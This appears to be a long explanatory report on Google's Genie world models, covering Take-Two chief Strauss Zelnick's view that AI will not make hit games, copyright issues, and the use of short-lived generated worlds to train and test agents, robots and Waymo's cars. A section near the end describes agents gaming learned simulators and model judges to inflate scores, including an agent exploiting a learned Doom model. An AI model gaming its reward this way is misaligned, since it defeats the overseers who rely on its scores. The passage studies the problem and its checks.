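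### What Zelnick called laughable

Zelnick gave his best-known reply in a mid-March interview with the trade newsletter The Game Business, unconnected with the GDC talk the week before. Asked whether tools like Project Genie could level the playing field for people who want to make games like *Grand Theft Auto*, he replied, "Not even the littlest bit." Video Games Chronicle's *Take-Two CEO says it’s ‘laughable’ to say AI like Google Project Genie* quotes the reply at length.

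The claim he called laughable was that an individual could push a button, generate a hit and bring it to many millions of consumers. He said such tools "won't help you create hits", but he didn't say that AI could never make a playable game.

Zelnick argues that games are already easy enough to make that thousands appear every year, yet the hits "all cluster among the large entertainment companies". The occasional exception is an independent studio, usually a well-funded one. If so, the difficulty of making a game can't be the main obstacle to having a hit, and a tool that removes that difficulty won't produce one. AI helps with assets, meaning the models, pictures, sounds and other materials that go into a game. Whether an asset takes six weeks or one press of a button, Zelnick said, "at the end of the day, you have an asset."

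He made the same point about music. A person can already type a prompt and get a professional-sounding song. He thinks such a song makes a nice birthday greeting, but that nobody would choose to hear it twice.

Reports of the interview often add another premise, that AI models learn from datasets and datasets are "backward-looking". Zelnick made that argument five months earlier, at a CNBC summit in October 2025. PCGamesInsider.biz's *Take-Two's Zelnick thinks AI would make a bad GTA game* quotes his conclusion that a *Grand Theft Auto* made by AI would be "pretty derivative".

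Zelnick has a financial interest in this question. He has run Take-Two since 2011, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), and when he gave the interview the company was preparing a game that industry analysts estimated had cost between $1 billion and $1.5 billion. Fortune reported the estimate, which Take-Two would not confirm. A publisher that spends so much on one game needs investors to believe that hits will stay scarce and that large companies will keep making them.

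However, he told The Game Business in February that Take-Two had "hundreds of AI pilots and implementations" under way and that Genie's release was "a great sign of things to come". In an interview with GamesIndustry.biz, which Update Gamers reproduces, he made an exception for creative work, saying that generative AI had "zero part" in what Take-Two's studio Rockstar was building for GTA VI.

His position has some tension. If AI makes Take-Two's teams faster and lets them do "cooler and cooler things", it should do the same for a team of three. Large companies would keep the same advantage only if they owe their hits mostly to things AI doesn't make cheaper, such as famous series, marketing budgets and experienced designers.

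### Where hits come from

Games are plentiful. Steam, the main shop for PC games, alone adds more than ten thousand a year, and most of them sell very little.

A single hit game can take a large share of the audience. Smith (2026) reports in *GTA VI’s launch causes 26% drop in live-service game attention* that GTA VI drew a record 31.4% of all measured gaming attention in its first week, while attention to live-service games (those that their makers keep updating for years) fell by 26%. These figures measure attention rather than revenue, and the launch week of the year's biggest game isn't typical. A hit can also keep selling for years. Fortune reports that the previous game in the series took in $1 billion in three days in 2013 and has since sold more than 215 million copies.

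Money also buys an audience. In *GTA VI awareness and participation is very strong indeed*, an interview with Takahashi (2026) ten days before the launch, Zelnick described a worldwide campaign of outdoor, television and social media advertising. Miami's basketball team was also due to play a match as Vice City, the game's fictional version of Miami. A solo developer with a world model has no equivalent campaign, however long the generated world lasts. This is good support for the last part of Zelnick's claim, about reaching many millions of people.

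His claim that successful independents are generally well funded is weaker. Markus Persson wrote the first version of *Minecraft* by himself, and it became one of the best-selling games ever. Steve Allison, who runs the Epic Games Store, seems to think such successes are common enough to build a strategy around. He told The Game Business that the developers he most wants are small ones whose first game "blows up", and gave as examples *Schedule 1* and "the two-person team that just builds the thing that they love". He said many of them have little exposure to the industry. Epic lets developers keep all of the first $1 million they earn in its store, partly to attract such people. Allison has a store to promote, but he would have no reason to pursue these developers if they never made hits.

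Roblox is more evidence against the premise. Its users make the games with simple tools that the company supplies, and people play them on its platform. *Grow a Garden*, a farming game whose first version a teenager reportedly made in a few days, had more than 20 million people playing at once at its peak in 2025. The $9 billion fall in August suggests that investors also treat these games as a serious business. GamesRadar+'s *Roblox value tanks 72% as viral hits dry up* links the company's longer decline to a shortage of new hits.

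So cheap tools and tiny teams can produce hits. But a player on Roblox can enter a new game within seconds, and Roblox's recommendations decide which games most people see. The teenager didn't need to take over a city because the platform already had an audience. The people behind these games also did much more than press a button once. They designed rules, watched how players responded and changed the game.

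Even if large companies make most hits now, individuals and tiny teams could match them by releasing many more games. Suppose large companies release 200 games a year and one in ten is a hit, while individuals and tiny teams release 20,000 and one in 10,000 is a hit. Large companies then make 20 of the 22 hits, or 91%. If AI let the smaller developers make ten times as many games and their success rate stayed the same, they would also have 20 hits.

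The extra games would probably be worse on average, because many would be made with little effort. If the additional 180,000 games succeeded only a tenth as often, they would add about two hits, and small teams would have 16% of the total instead of 9%. These numbers are invented, but the disagreement between Zelnick and the investors who sold in January is largely about that success rate, which nobody has measured.

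Small games could also hurt large publishers without any of them becoming hits. People have limited time to play, as the fall in attention to live-service games showed. If a million people each spent an evening a week in worlds that only they and their friends visited, no single world would be a hit, but publishers would still lose those evenings. Zelnick described the pessimists' case as the belief that "everyone can create hits", but investors could have had the more modest worry that many small games would together take up players' time.

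### Music and old data

Zelnick's comparison with music is weaker than the rest of his argument. In November 2025, four months before the interview, a song credited to an AI-generated act called Breaking Rust topped Billboard's chart of country music downloads. A few thousand sales can be enough for that, so the song was a small hit at best. Still, some people paid for an AI song and presumably meant to hear it more than once.

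The argument about backward-looking data is too broad, because human designers also learn from existing games. Take-Two's own business depends heavily on sequels, including a new basketball game every year. A model trained on old material can combine it in ways nobody has seen before, as DeepMind showed with its stream of pink satin running through a meadow. The person who writes the prompt can also contribute an idea that isn't in the data.

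Zelnick went further when he told CNBC that no AI model can be creative "by definition" because it is driven by data. That definition doesn't settle whether players will enjoy what a model makes. It is more useful to ask whether a model can identify which of its new combinations would be fun for forty hours, and on that question Zelnick offers a prediction without evidence. A designer can find out by testing a game on people and revising it, and AI systems could take part in that process too.

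Players may also object to AI on principle. In December 2025 the publisher Running With Scissors cancelled a planned game after complaints about AI-generated graphics in its trailer, and the Indie Game Awards withdrew its Game of the Year prize from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* because the game had launched with some AI-generated textures. Sherwood News infers that AI-made games face an almost certain backlash. The second case is also evidence against that, since the textures didn't stop a great many people from buying and admiring the game. It also fits Zelnick's distinction between making assets and making hits, since people made the game and used AI for a few of its assets.

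### Why a longer memory would not refute him

Zelnick's argument would still apply if generated worlds lasted much longer. If a later Genie model could keep a city consistent for a hundred hours, with working missions and exact scores, everyone else could generate such cities too, so having one would no longer set a game apart. A game's maker would still need an idea that people preferred to thousands of others, and a way to tell them about it.

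Several people who agreed with him that the market had overreacted gave reasons that are more exposed to technical progress.

| Who | Reason for doubting the threat | Would longer and more exact worlds weaken it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strauss Zelnick, Take-Two | Tools make assets, while hits cluster among large companies | No |
| Robert Coolbrith, Evercore ISI | Creativity matters, and players want to be where other players are | No |
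| Andrew Marok, Raymond James | Large games need exact rules, and Take-Two's value lies in reaching huge audiences | Partly |
| Matthew Bromberg, Unity | The output varies too much for games that must play the same way each time | Yes, if they became exact as well as longer |
| Piotr Poniatowski, mBank | Worlds last a minute, and users can't crouch, climb, dodge or shoot | Yes |

Poniatowski called Project Genie a "one-minute-long walking simulator generator". That was fair in February, but by November Google had extended Genie 3's sessions to three minutes. FinalBoss' *Why Take-Two Says Google’s Project Genie Wasn’t Worth the GTA 6 Sell-Off* reports that Karl Slatoff, another Take-Two executive, described Genie as interactive video and not a game engine. His argument also relied on current limitations, so a better model could make it obsolete without affecting his chief executive's argument.

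Poniatowski's second argument doesn't have this weakness. He expected the largest developers to benefit most from tools like Genie, with famous series and strong stories protecting them, while small studios faced more competition from people working alone with AI. If he is right, cheaper tools would put small studios at a greater disadvantage, an even bleaker forecast for them than Zelnick's.

Zelnick's argument holds however much the technology improves, which is also a reason for caution, because no demonstration by DeepMind could count against it. Evidence against it would have to come from sales. A game that one person made mostly by prompting, released without a large publisher, would be a counterexample if millions of people played it for months. One such game might be luck, but several in a year would be hard to attribute to luck.

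### The case against Zelnick

Bromberg, Unity's chief executive, has come closest to promising games at the push of a button. He told investors in February that the company's upgraded AI would let developers "prompt full casual games into existence with natural language only". He wasn't referring to world models, which he said would complement engines rather than replace them. Unity would use their video as raw material and rebuild it as scenes with fixed rules. Like Zelnick, he was defending his own company's shares, but the product he described might make Zelnick's imagined individual more plausible.

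Google has since supplied some of what that individual lacks. Playground, an experimental product it announced with Unity in October, lets adults make games from written prompts without coding. A more advanced version, Unity Spark, is due later in 2026. Moadel reports that Playground's games will appear across Google's consumer products, with leaderboards and matchmaking. If Google shows a promising game to a large enough audience, the game's maker may not need a publisher to market it.

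This is a better objection to Zelnick than any improvement in Genie's memory, because it addresses distribution as well as production. Roblox suggests that a platform can turn amateurs' games into hits, but also that the platform's owner gains a lot of power over which ones succeed. If that happened on Google's platform, large companies would still control access to the audience, but they would be technology companies rather than publishers like Take-Two.

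Investors seem to have viewed the announcement similarly. Roblox fell 4% that morning and Take-Two only 0.3%, which Moadel takes as a sign that the market thought publishers were fairly safe. Investors had sold Take-Two heavily in January over a product that couldn't make games, but they hardly reacted in October to one that could. They may now share Zelnick's view. But the release of GTA VI was only six weeks away, which could also explain the small drop, and one morning's trading is weak evidence for either explanation.

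Ben Feder, who ran Take-Two before Zelnick, expects a bigger change in how large games are made. Takahashi (2026) reports in *GTA VI's cultural moment shows gaming at its most powerful* that Feder thinks GTA VI may be the last blockbuster built the old way. Feder could be right about production and Zelnick about hits if the next blockbuster comes from a large company that used AI throughout.

Collins (2026), in *‘My firm is more interested in what AI can do to radically*, reports a similar forecast from "the former boss behind GTA IV", probably Feder again, since he ran Take-Two when that game came out. He expects players to fall in love with generative AI once it changes how games play, instead of just making them cheaper. In January, Van Dreunen similarly told Kachwala that he expected a real transformation only when AI-based design creates experiences "uniquely its own".

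Their argument challenges Zelnick's assumption that AI will be used to make more of the same kind of game. A world that generates a new place wherever the player walks, or a character who can talk about anything, isn't a cheaper version of an existing asset. Zelnick's claim that tools "are not entertainment experiences" is also less clear-cut for a product like Project Genie, where the entertainment is exploring what the tool makes.

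Collins isn't fully convinced and writes that AI in games is still waiting for its *Toy Story* moment. The comparison supports both sides. *Toy Story* made Pixar, which had never released a feature film, one of the most successful studios in the world, so a new technology can create new hit-makers. But the film also took years of work by Pixar's skilled animators and writers, and Disney distributed it.

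### What changed after Genie 4

Zelnick's view had not changed two weeks after DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October. On Take-Two's November earnings call, he said that recent advances had made assets easier to create, but that making a big hit would be as hard as ever. GamesRadar+'s *GTA 6 CEO says AI will make creating games easier* quotes him as saying, "Hit creation remains the purview of human beings." The article's writer was unimpressed and thought he sounded like every other games executive talking about AI.

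The reaction in China was similar. Yicai's *谷歌Genie 4来了，“一句话生成世界”更近了* (2026) repeats one internet user's joke that games studios must be having a very long meeting that day. It also quotes an earlier interview with Zhang Junbo, who heads Unity's Chinese business and said he didn't really believe in making a game from one sentence. He expects AI to transform a production process that used to need dozens of specialists, while the engine becomes the control desk that connects models, assets, code and publishing. Like Bromberg, he predicts the future in which Unity would do best.

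GTA VI, which Zelnick said was made without generative AI, showed in November that a very expensive game from a large company could still dominate the market. Its success didn't settle whether tools like Genie can make hit games, because nobody had released a comparable game made with Genie 4. By early December, developers had been able to use Genie 4 for less than three weeks.

### Copyright

Some of the first worlds people made with Project Genie imitated Nintendo games, including Peters's *Zelda* lookalike. Other users shared videos with copyrighted characters in the days after the release. Nintendo Life called the product a plagiarism tool and asked when Nintendo's lawyers would act.

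Game companies could argue that training on footage of their games without permission infringes their copyright. DeepMind hasn't disclosed what it trained Genie 3 on, which makes that claim harder for outsiders to assess. Companies could also object to output that shows a recognisable character, whatever the training data was. Better consistency would strengthen the second objection, because a character who keeps the right face, clothes and sword for an hour is a closer copy than one who blurs after thirty seconds.

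Copyright also makes it harder to turn a generated world into a lasting business. Anyone who sold a game starring Nintendo's hero could expect a legal complaint from the company. Even if a world is original, its maker may not own it. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control to count as the author of the result. A rival might therefore be free to copy the generated parts of a successful game. Developers who add their own writing, art and code have a stronger claim, at least to what they added.

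Copyright protects the way a game expresses its rules but not the rules themselves, so an AI-made clone with new characters and pictures may be legal. In November, Zelnick told interviewers that attempts to reverse-engineer games with AI were no financial threat to Take-Two but did worry him creatively (Kicevski, 2026, *Take-Two's Strauss Zelnick Sees an IP Double Standard in AI Game Cloning*). He also criticised Anthropic and OpenAI by name and found it "ironic" to "stomp on someone else's IP" (intellectual property), GamesRadar+ reports in *Ahead of GTA 6, Take-Two CEO calls out Anthropic and OpenAI*. The irony is presumably that AI companies guard their own. His lack of financial concern is at least consistent with what he said in March, since a copy of *Grand Theft Auto* would lack the series' name and players.

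## What short-lived worlds can be used for

DeepMind developed Genie mainly to train and test AI agents. Philip Ball and Stephen Spencer, who helped build Genie 3, call world models a step on the path to AGI in the abstract of a talk on the model, because agents could practise in an "unlimited curriculum" of simulated environments. heise online interviewed two members of the team in 2026 and reports that they think mostly of robotics and disaster simulation, although outsiders tend to think of games first.

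A limit of a minute or two restricts the length of each lesson but not the number of lessons. A thousand hours of practice would fill 60,000 one-minute worlds. That would cost an outside lab about $363,000 at the price Google charges developers for Genie 4, and take about four days with ten sessions running at once. DeepMind has had useful results from robot simulations lasting eight seconds, so TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* was too pessimistic about agents when it judged that a few minutes was too short to be "meaningfully useful to agents or people".

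### How an agent learns in a generated world

The clearest published example uses SIMA 2, the game-playing agent that DeepMind showed at GDC. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes the agent as a small Gemini model trained further on recorded gameplay. It sees the screen and outputs key presses and mouse movements, so it can use a Genie world as a person does. The further training makes a large difference. Without it, the same small model completed only 3.2% of the tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. Knowing a lot about the world evidently doesn't teach a model to act in it, so DeepMind wants places for agents to practise.

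In Genie 3, the practice runs in a loop:

1. Genie generates a place, such as a candy store, and the agent receives a task, such as finding a lollipop.
2. The agent chooses its actions from the recent frames, and Genie generates the next frames from those actions. Genie has no information about the task, so it doesn't deliberately help the agent.
3. A separate Gemini model rates a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. Its instructions cover whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
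4. The team trains the agent on the scored attempts and repeats the process with the improved agent.

The SIMA Team trained the agent this way in urban worlds and then tested it in natural ones. Most of the tasks involved finding the way to something. The agent improved on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural tasks, which included walking to a red mushroom. Since the two kinds of world look very different, the agent had probably learned something general about getting around. But Genie 3 generated both, so the result doesn't show that the skill would carry over to real streets or forests.

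The scoring is another weakness. A game engine could compare the agent's coordinates with the lollipop's, but Genie stores no coordinates, so a person or a model has to judge the video. The SIMA Team adjusted Gemini's instructions until its scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of attempts. This was a reasonable precaution, but the team used Gemini's scores both to train the agent and to measure its improvement, so part of the gain could come from behavior that Gemini scores highly but people would not. In some of its tests on ordinary games, the team had five people rate each video. Doing the same for the Genie attempts would show how much of the 25-point gain is real.

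The team also ran the loop in *ASKA*, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on. At first the agent passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but it eventually passed all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players. In a longer experiment, Gemini also chose the tasks, concentrating on skills the agent was bad at. The resulting agent could build a shelter within an hour when people gave it instructions. *ASKA* runs on an ordinary game engine, which preserved the agent's wood and tools for the whole hour, far longer than a Genie world would have.

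### Which tasks fit in a minute

Whether a task suits a short-lived world depends on how long the task takes and how long the agent must go without seeing something it needs. The times below are rough estimates, except the hour for the shelter.

| Task | Time needed | What has to stay consistent | Does it fit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picking up a block | 5–10 seconds | Objects in plain view | Yes |
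| Driving round a stopped lorry | 10–20 seconds | Traffic hidden for a few seconds | Yes |
| Walking to a visible mushroom | 10–40 seconds | The mushroom and the ground ahead | Yes |
| Clearing a table of ten items | 1–2 minutes | Items in view and the contents of a cupboard | Only just |
| Searching a building with 24 rooms | At least 4 minutes | Rooms last seen several minutes ago | No |
| Building a shelter in *ASKA* | Up to an hour | Materials, tools and half-finished walls | No |

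Searching a building fails because of Genie's one-minute memory, a less obvious problem than the time limit. Suppose an agent has to find a key and spends ten seconds in each room. By the time it reaches the eighth room, the first has dropped out of memory. If the agent goes back, Genie may generate that room afresh, and this time there could be a key on the table. An agent trained on many such buildings might learn to wait a minute and search the same room again, which wouldn't help it find a key in a real building.

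Developers could cut a long task into pieces and generate a new world for each, starting one with the agent at the front door and another with the agent holding the key. The agent could then practise every piece but would get little practice at connecting them. If it succeeded at each of 20 pieces 95% of the time, it would complete all 20 only about 36% of the time. It would also never learn that a mistake in the first minute can make it fail in the twentieth.

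Longer worlds wouldn't solve this immediately, because the agents have limits too. The SIMA Team reports that SIMA 2 struggles with very long tasks and that its memory is fairly short because it must respond quickly.

### Elephants and wrong-way trucks

Short simulations work well for driving because a car rarely returns to a street it has just left. At 30 miles an hour, it covers about 130 metres in ten seconds. The simulation must keep track of a cyclist who disappears behind a van for three seconds, but that is well within Genie 3's visual memory.

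On 6 February, a week after Project Genie launched, Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced a simulator built on Genie 3. Waymo trained the model further so that it generates camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Its engineers can change a scene by rewriting the text prompt, moving other road users or changing how the car drives.

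Short-lived worlds are mainly attractive for simulating rare events. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, but even that much driving captures few of them. The company's examples include an elephant, a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it, and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. A simulator trained only on Waymo's own recordings would have little relevant data for such cases, whereas Genie 3 learned from a much wider range of videos. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo expects the work to help it expand into more markets.

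Engineers can also replay a recorded drive with a different decision, for example to find out whether a car that gave way could safely have gone ahead. Waymo says Gaussian splatting breaks down when the new route strays too far from the recorded one, because the cameras didn't record what was there. Waymo's own model fills the gap with realistic detail, which improves the picture but is still a guess. The replay may leave out a pedestrian who was standing behind a hedge, so it is safer to treat the result as a test on a similar street than as a finding about what would have happened that day.

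Waymo also had trouble with length. It notes that some situations, such as negotiating a narrow lane with another driver, take longer to play out, and that longer simulations are harder to compute and keep stable. It built a more efficient version of the model for them and shows some long drives at four times normal speed. The announcement gives no durations, and no figures for how well the car's behaviour in the simulator matches that on the road. The examples are impressive, but without such figures they are weak evidence that the simulator makes the cars safer.

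### Testing robots in generated video

DeepMind's robotics researchers have published the kind of comparison that Waymo left out. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's video generator Veo 2 instead of Genie. The researchers trained Veo 2 further on robot recordings until it could generate what the robot's four cameras would show from a picture of a scene and a series of planned arm positions. A policy, the trained program that controls the robot, then acts inside the generated video for eight seconds, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure.

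The team tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They then ran the same tests on real robots. The study, including later experiments, involved more than 1,600 real-world trials.

The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were too low overall. A developer could therefore use it to choose between two versions of a policy, but not to tell a customer how often the robot will succeed.

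The team measures ranking errors with a score called mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · Vᵢⱼ

Here n is the number of policies, Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and Vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80%, 60% and 55%, and the simulator swaps the last two. The first policy contributes 0 and the other two contribute 0.05 each, so the score is about 0.03. Swapping two policies with very different success rates would raise the score much more, which is sensible because that mistake would matter more to a developer.

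The researchers next used an image generator to add coloured cloths, small and large soft toys, and unfamiliar objects for the robot to pick up, and then rebuilt the scenes with real props. For their best policy, the simulator predicted that the toys would lower the success rate least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object most. Tests on the real robot confirmed this order, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates. This is encouraging, but with so few kinds of change, the correlation could be partly due to luck. The videos also showed why the robot failed. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a more familiar banana.

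Safety tests are probably the best use of the simulator, because running them for the first time with a real person's hand on the table could injure someone. In one generated scene, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and its gripper touched a human hand near the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still lying on it. The team repeated these scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour, so a hazard that appears in the simulator is worth checking on hardware. A simulated test that shows no hazard is weaker evidence, because the simulator may have failed to generate the accident.

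Choromanski and colleagues report that small objects are still difficult to simulate when the gripper touches them, and that in one video a new object appeared out of nowhere. They still aim to generate consistent video from several cameras for a minute or longer. They also want a model to do the scoring. In *WorldGym*, Yang uses a vision-language model to judge robot policies in an autoregressive world model, and also reports a high correlation with real success rates.

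### Genie 4 and the checkers-playing robot

No comparable test supports Genie 4's robotics demonstration. *谷歌发布新一代世界模型Genie 4，加强物理AI技术布局* (喻, 2026) reports that it shows Apollo, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik, playing checkers. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's large general-purpose model, breaks the instruction into steps, and Genie 4 generates video of the robot carrying them out. 喻 reports no result from a physical Apollo.

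Checkers partly suits a short-lived world because the board stays in view, so the model doesn't have to remember much that is off screen, and a single move takes only seconds. But every piece has to stay on its square, and a whole game would normally last longer than even the more generous two-minute figure for Genie 4. The demonstration shows that a planner can direct a generated robot, but not that a real robot could follow the same plan.

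Two weeks earlier, Google had described a robot that practised in an ordinary physics simulator before acting in the real world. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) explains how Argon controlled Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, so that it could throw away drink cans in a pedal bin. Argon first built a working copy of the bin in the MuJoCo simulator. There it practised balancing on three legs while pressing the pedal with the fourth, before Spot tried it on the real bin.

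Video models like Genie have an advantage over physics simulators partly because building each simulated object by hand takes a lot of time. If Argon can write the simulation itself, that advantage shrinks, and the simulated bin will still be there after an hour. Genie is more useful where the physics is hard to write down, as with crumpled cloth, a crowd or a flood.

### Learning the wrong lessons

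An agent that trains in a faulty world may learn things that are false. If objects often vanish when they leave the screen, the agent may stop trying to remember them because doing so has little value. It may also learn to exploit errors that raise its score. Genie generates whatever is out of view, and in a candy store it is likely to generate a lollipop, so an agent rewarded for finding one could learn to keep turning around until one appears.

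The classic case is from 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a small learned model of *Doom*. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing. It survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the model but only 193 in the actual game, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the model less predictable, the trick no longer worked reliably, and a new agent averaged 918 time steps in the model and 1,092 in the game. Genie is far more capable than that model, but training still rewards an agent for exploiting any error that raises its score.

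Shorter episodes are less likely to contain mistakes that matter to the task. Suppose a world makes such a mistake in 0.1% of steps, and there are ten steps per second. If the mistakes are independent, 92% of eight-second episodes will contain none, compared with 55% of one-minute episodes and 17% of three-minute episodes. Drift would make the longer episodes worse than this. A developer who doubles the length of a world without making it more accurate may therefore get worse training data.

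Training an agent across thousands of worlds also discourages tricks that depend on the layout of one, such as a candy store, because they don't work in the others. But this variety doesn't correct errors that all the worlds share. For example, Genie 3 often fails to follow key presses exactly, so every world it generates could teach an agent to expect unreliable controls.

That leaves checks against reality, the most convincing answer and the most expensive. The Veo study shows that they can work, but it tested policies that had learned from real demonstrations and so had no opportunity to adapt to the simulator's mistakes. A policy trained inside the simulator could adapt to them, so the good correlation between simulated and real scores might not hold. Even choosing the best of a thousand versions by simulated score would favour some that scored well because of the simulator's errors.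 Developers would need to keep running real trials during training and stop when the simulated scores rose but the real ones didn't.

They can also work around known faults. In another of Rao's examples, Gemini Omni serves as the video world model, and Argon directs a pair of robot hands in it to spell "ARGON" with Scrabble tiles in 33 steps. Argon has instructions to keep idle hands from blocking the camera's view of the objects, and to state which parts of the table become empty after something moves. Otherwise, a tile might presumably change behind a hand or reappear in its old place. This help improves the video but hides faults that an agent trained in the same world would encounter.

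### Film planning and game prototypes

People can often accept a world that doesn't last, especially if they only want to try out an idea. 喻 lists film production, game development and interactive education among the possible uses of world models. In January, Rivas and colleagues named animation, fiction and historical settings. These are mostly suggestions so far. According to 喻, Diego Rivas told reporters in October that Genie 4 was at an early stage and that it was still unclear what form the product would take.

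Short-lived worlds look useful for planning films, because few shots last as long as a minute. A director could describe an alley, try several camera movements through it, add rain halfway through and download the video to show the crew. But if the director wants the same alley the next day, Project Genie might put the doors in different places. Marble, from the start-up World Labs, is better suited to reusing a location because it makes spatially consistent 3D worlds that people can edit and explore for longer.

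Google DeepMind has promoted Genie as an easy way to prototype interactive experiences since Genie 2, although it then had in mind researchers who needed new environments for agents (Google DeepMind, 2024). A game designer could use Genie 4 to find out whether a stained-glass canyon is worth flying through before anyone spends a month building it. Ten one-minute attempts would cost about $60. The designer would learn a lot about how the place looks but very little about how the game would play, because the controls respond too slowly for even a well-designed jump to feel good.
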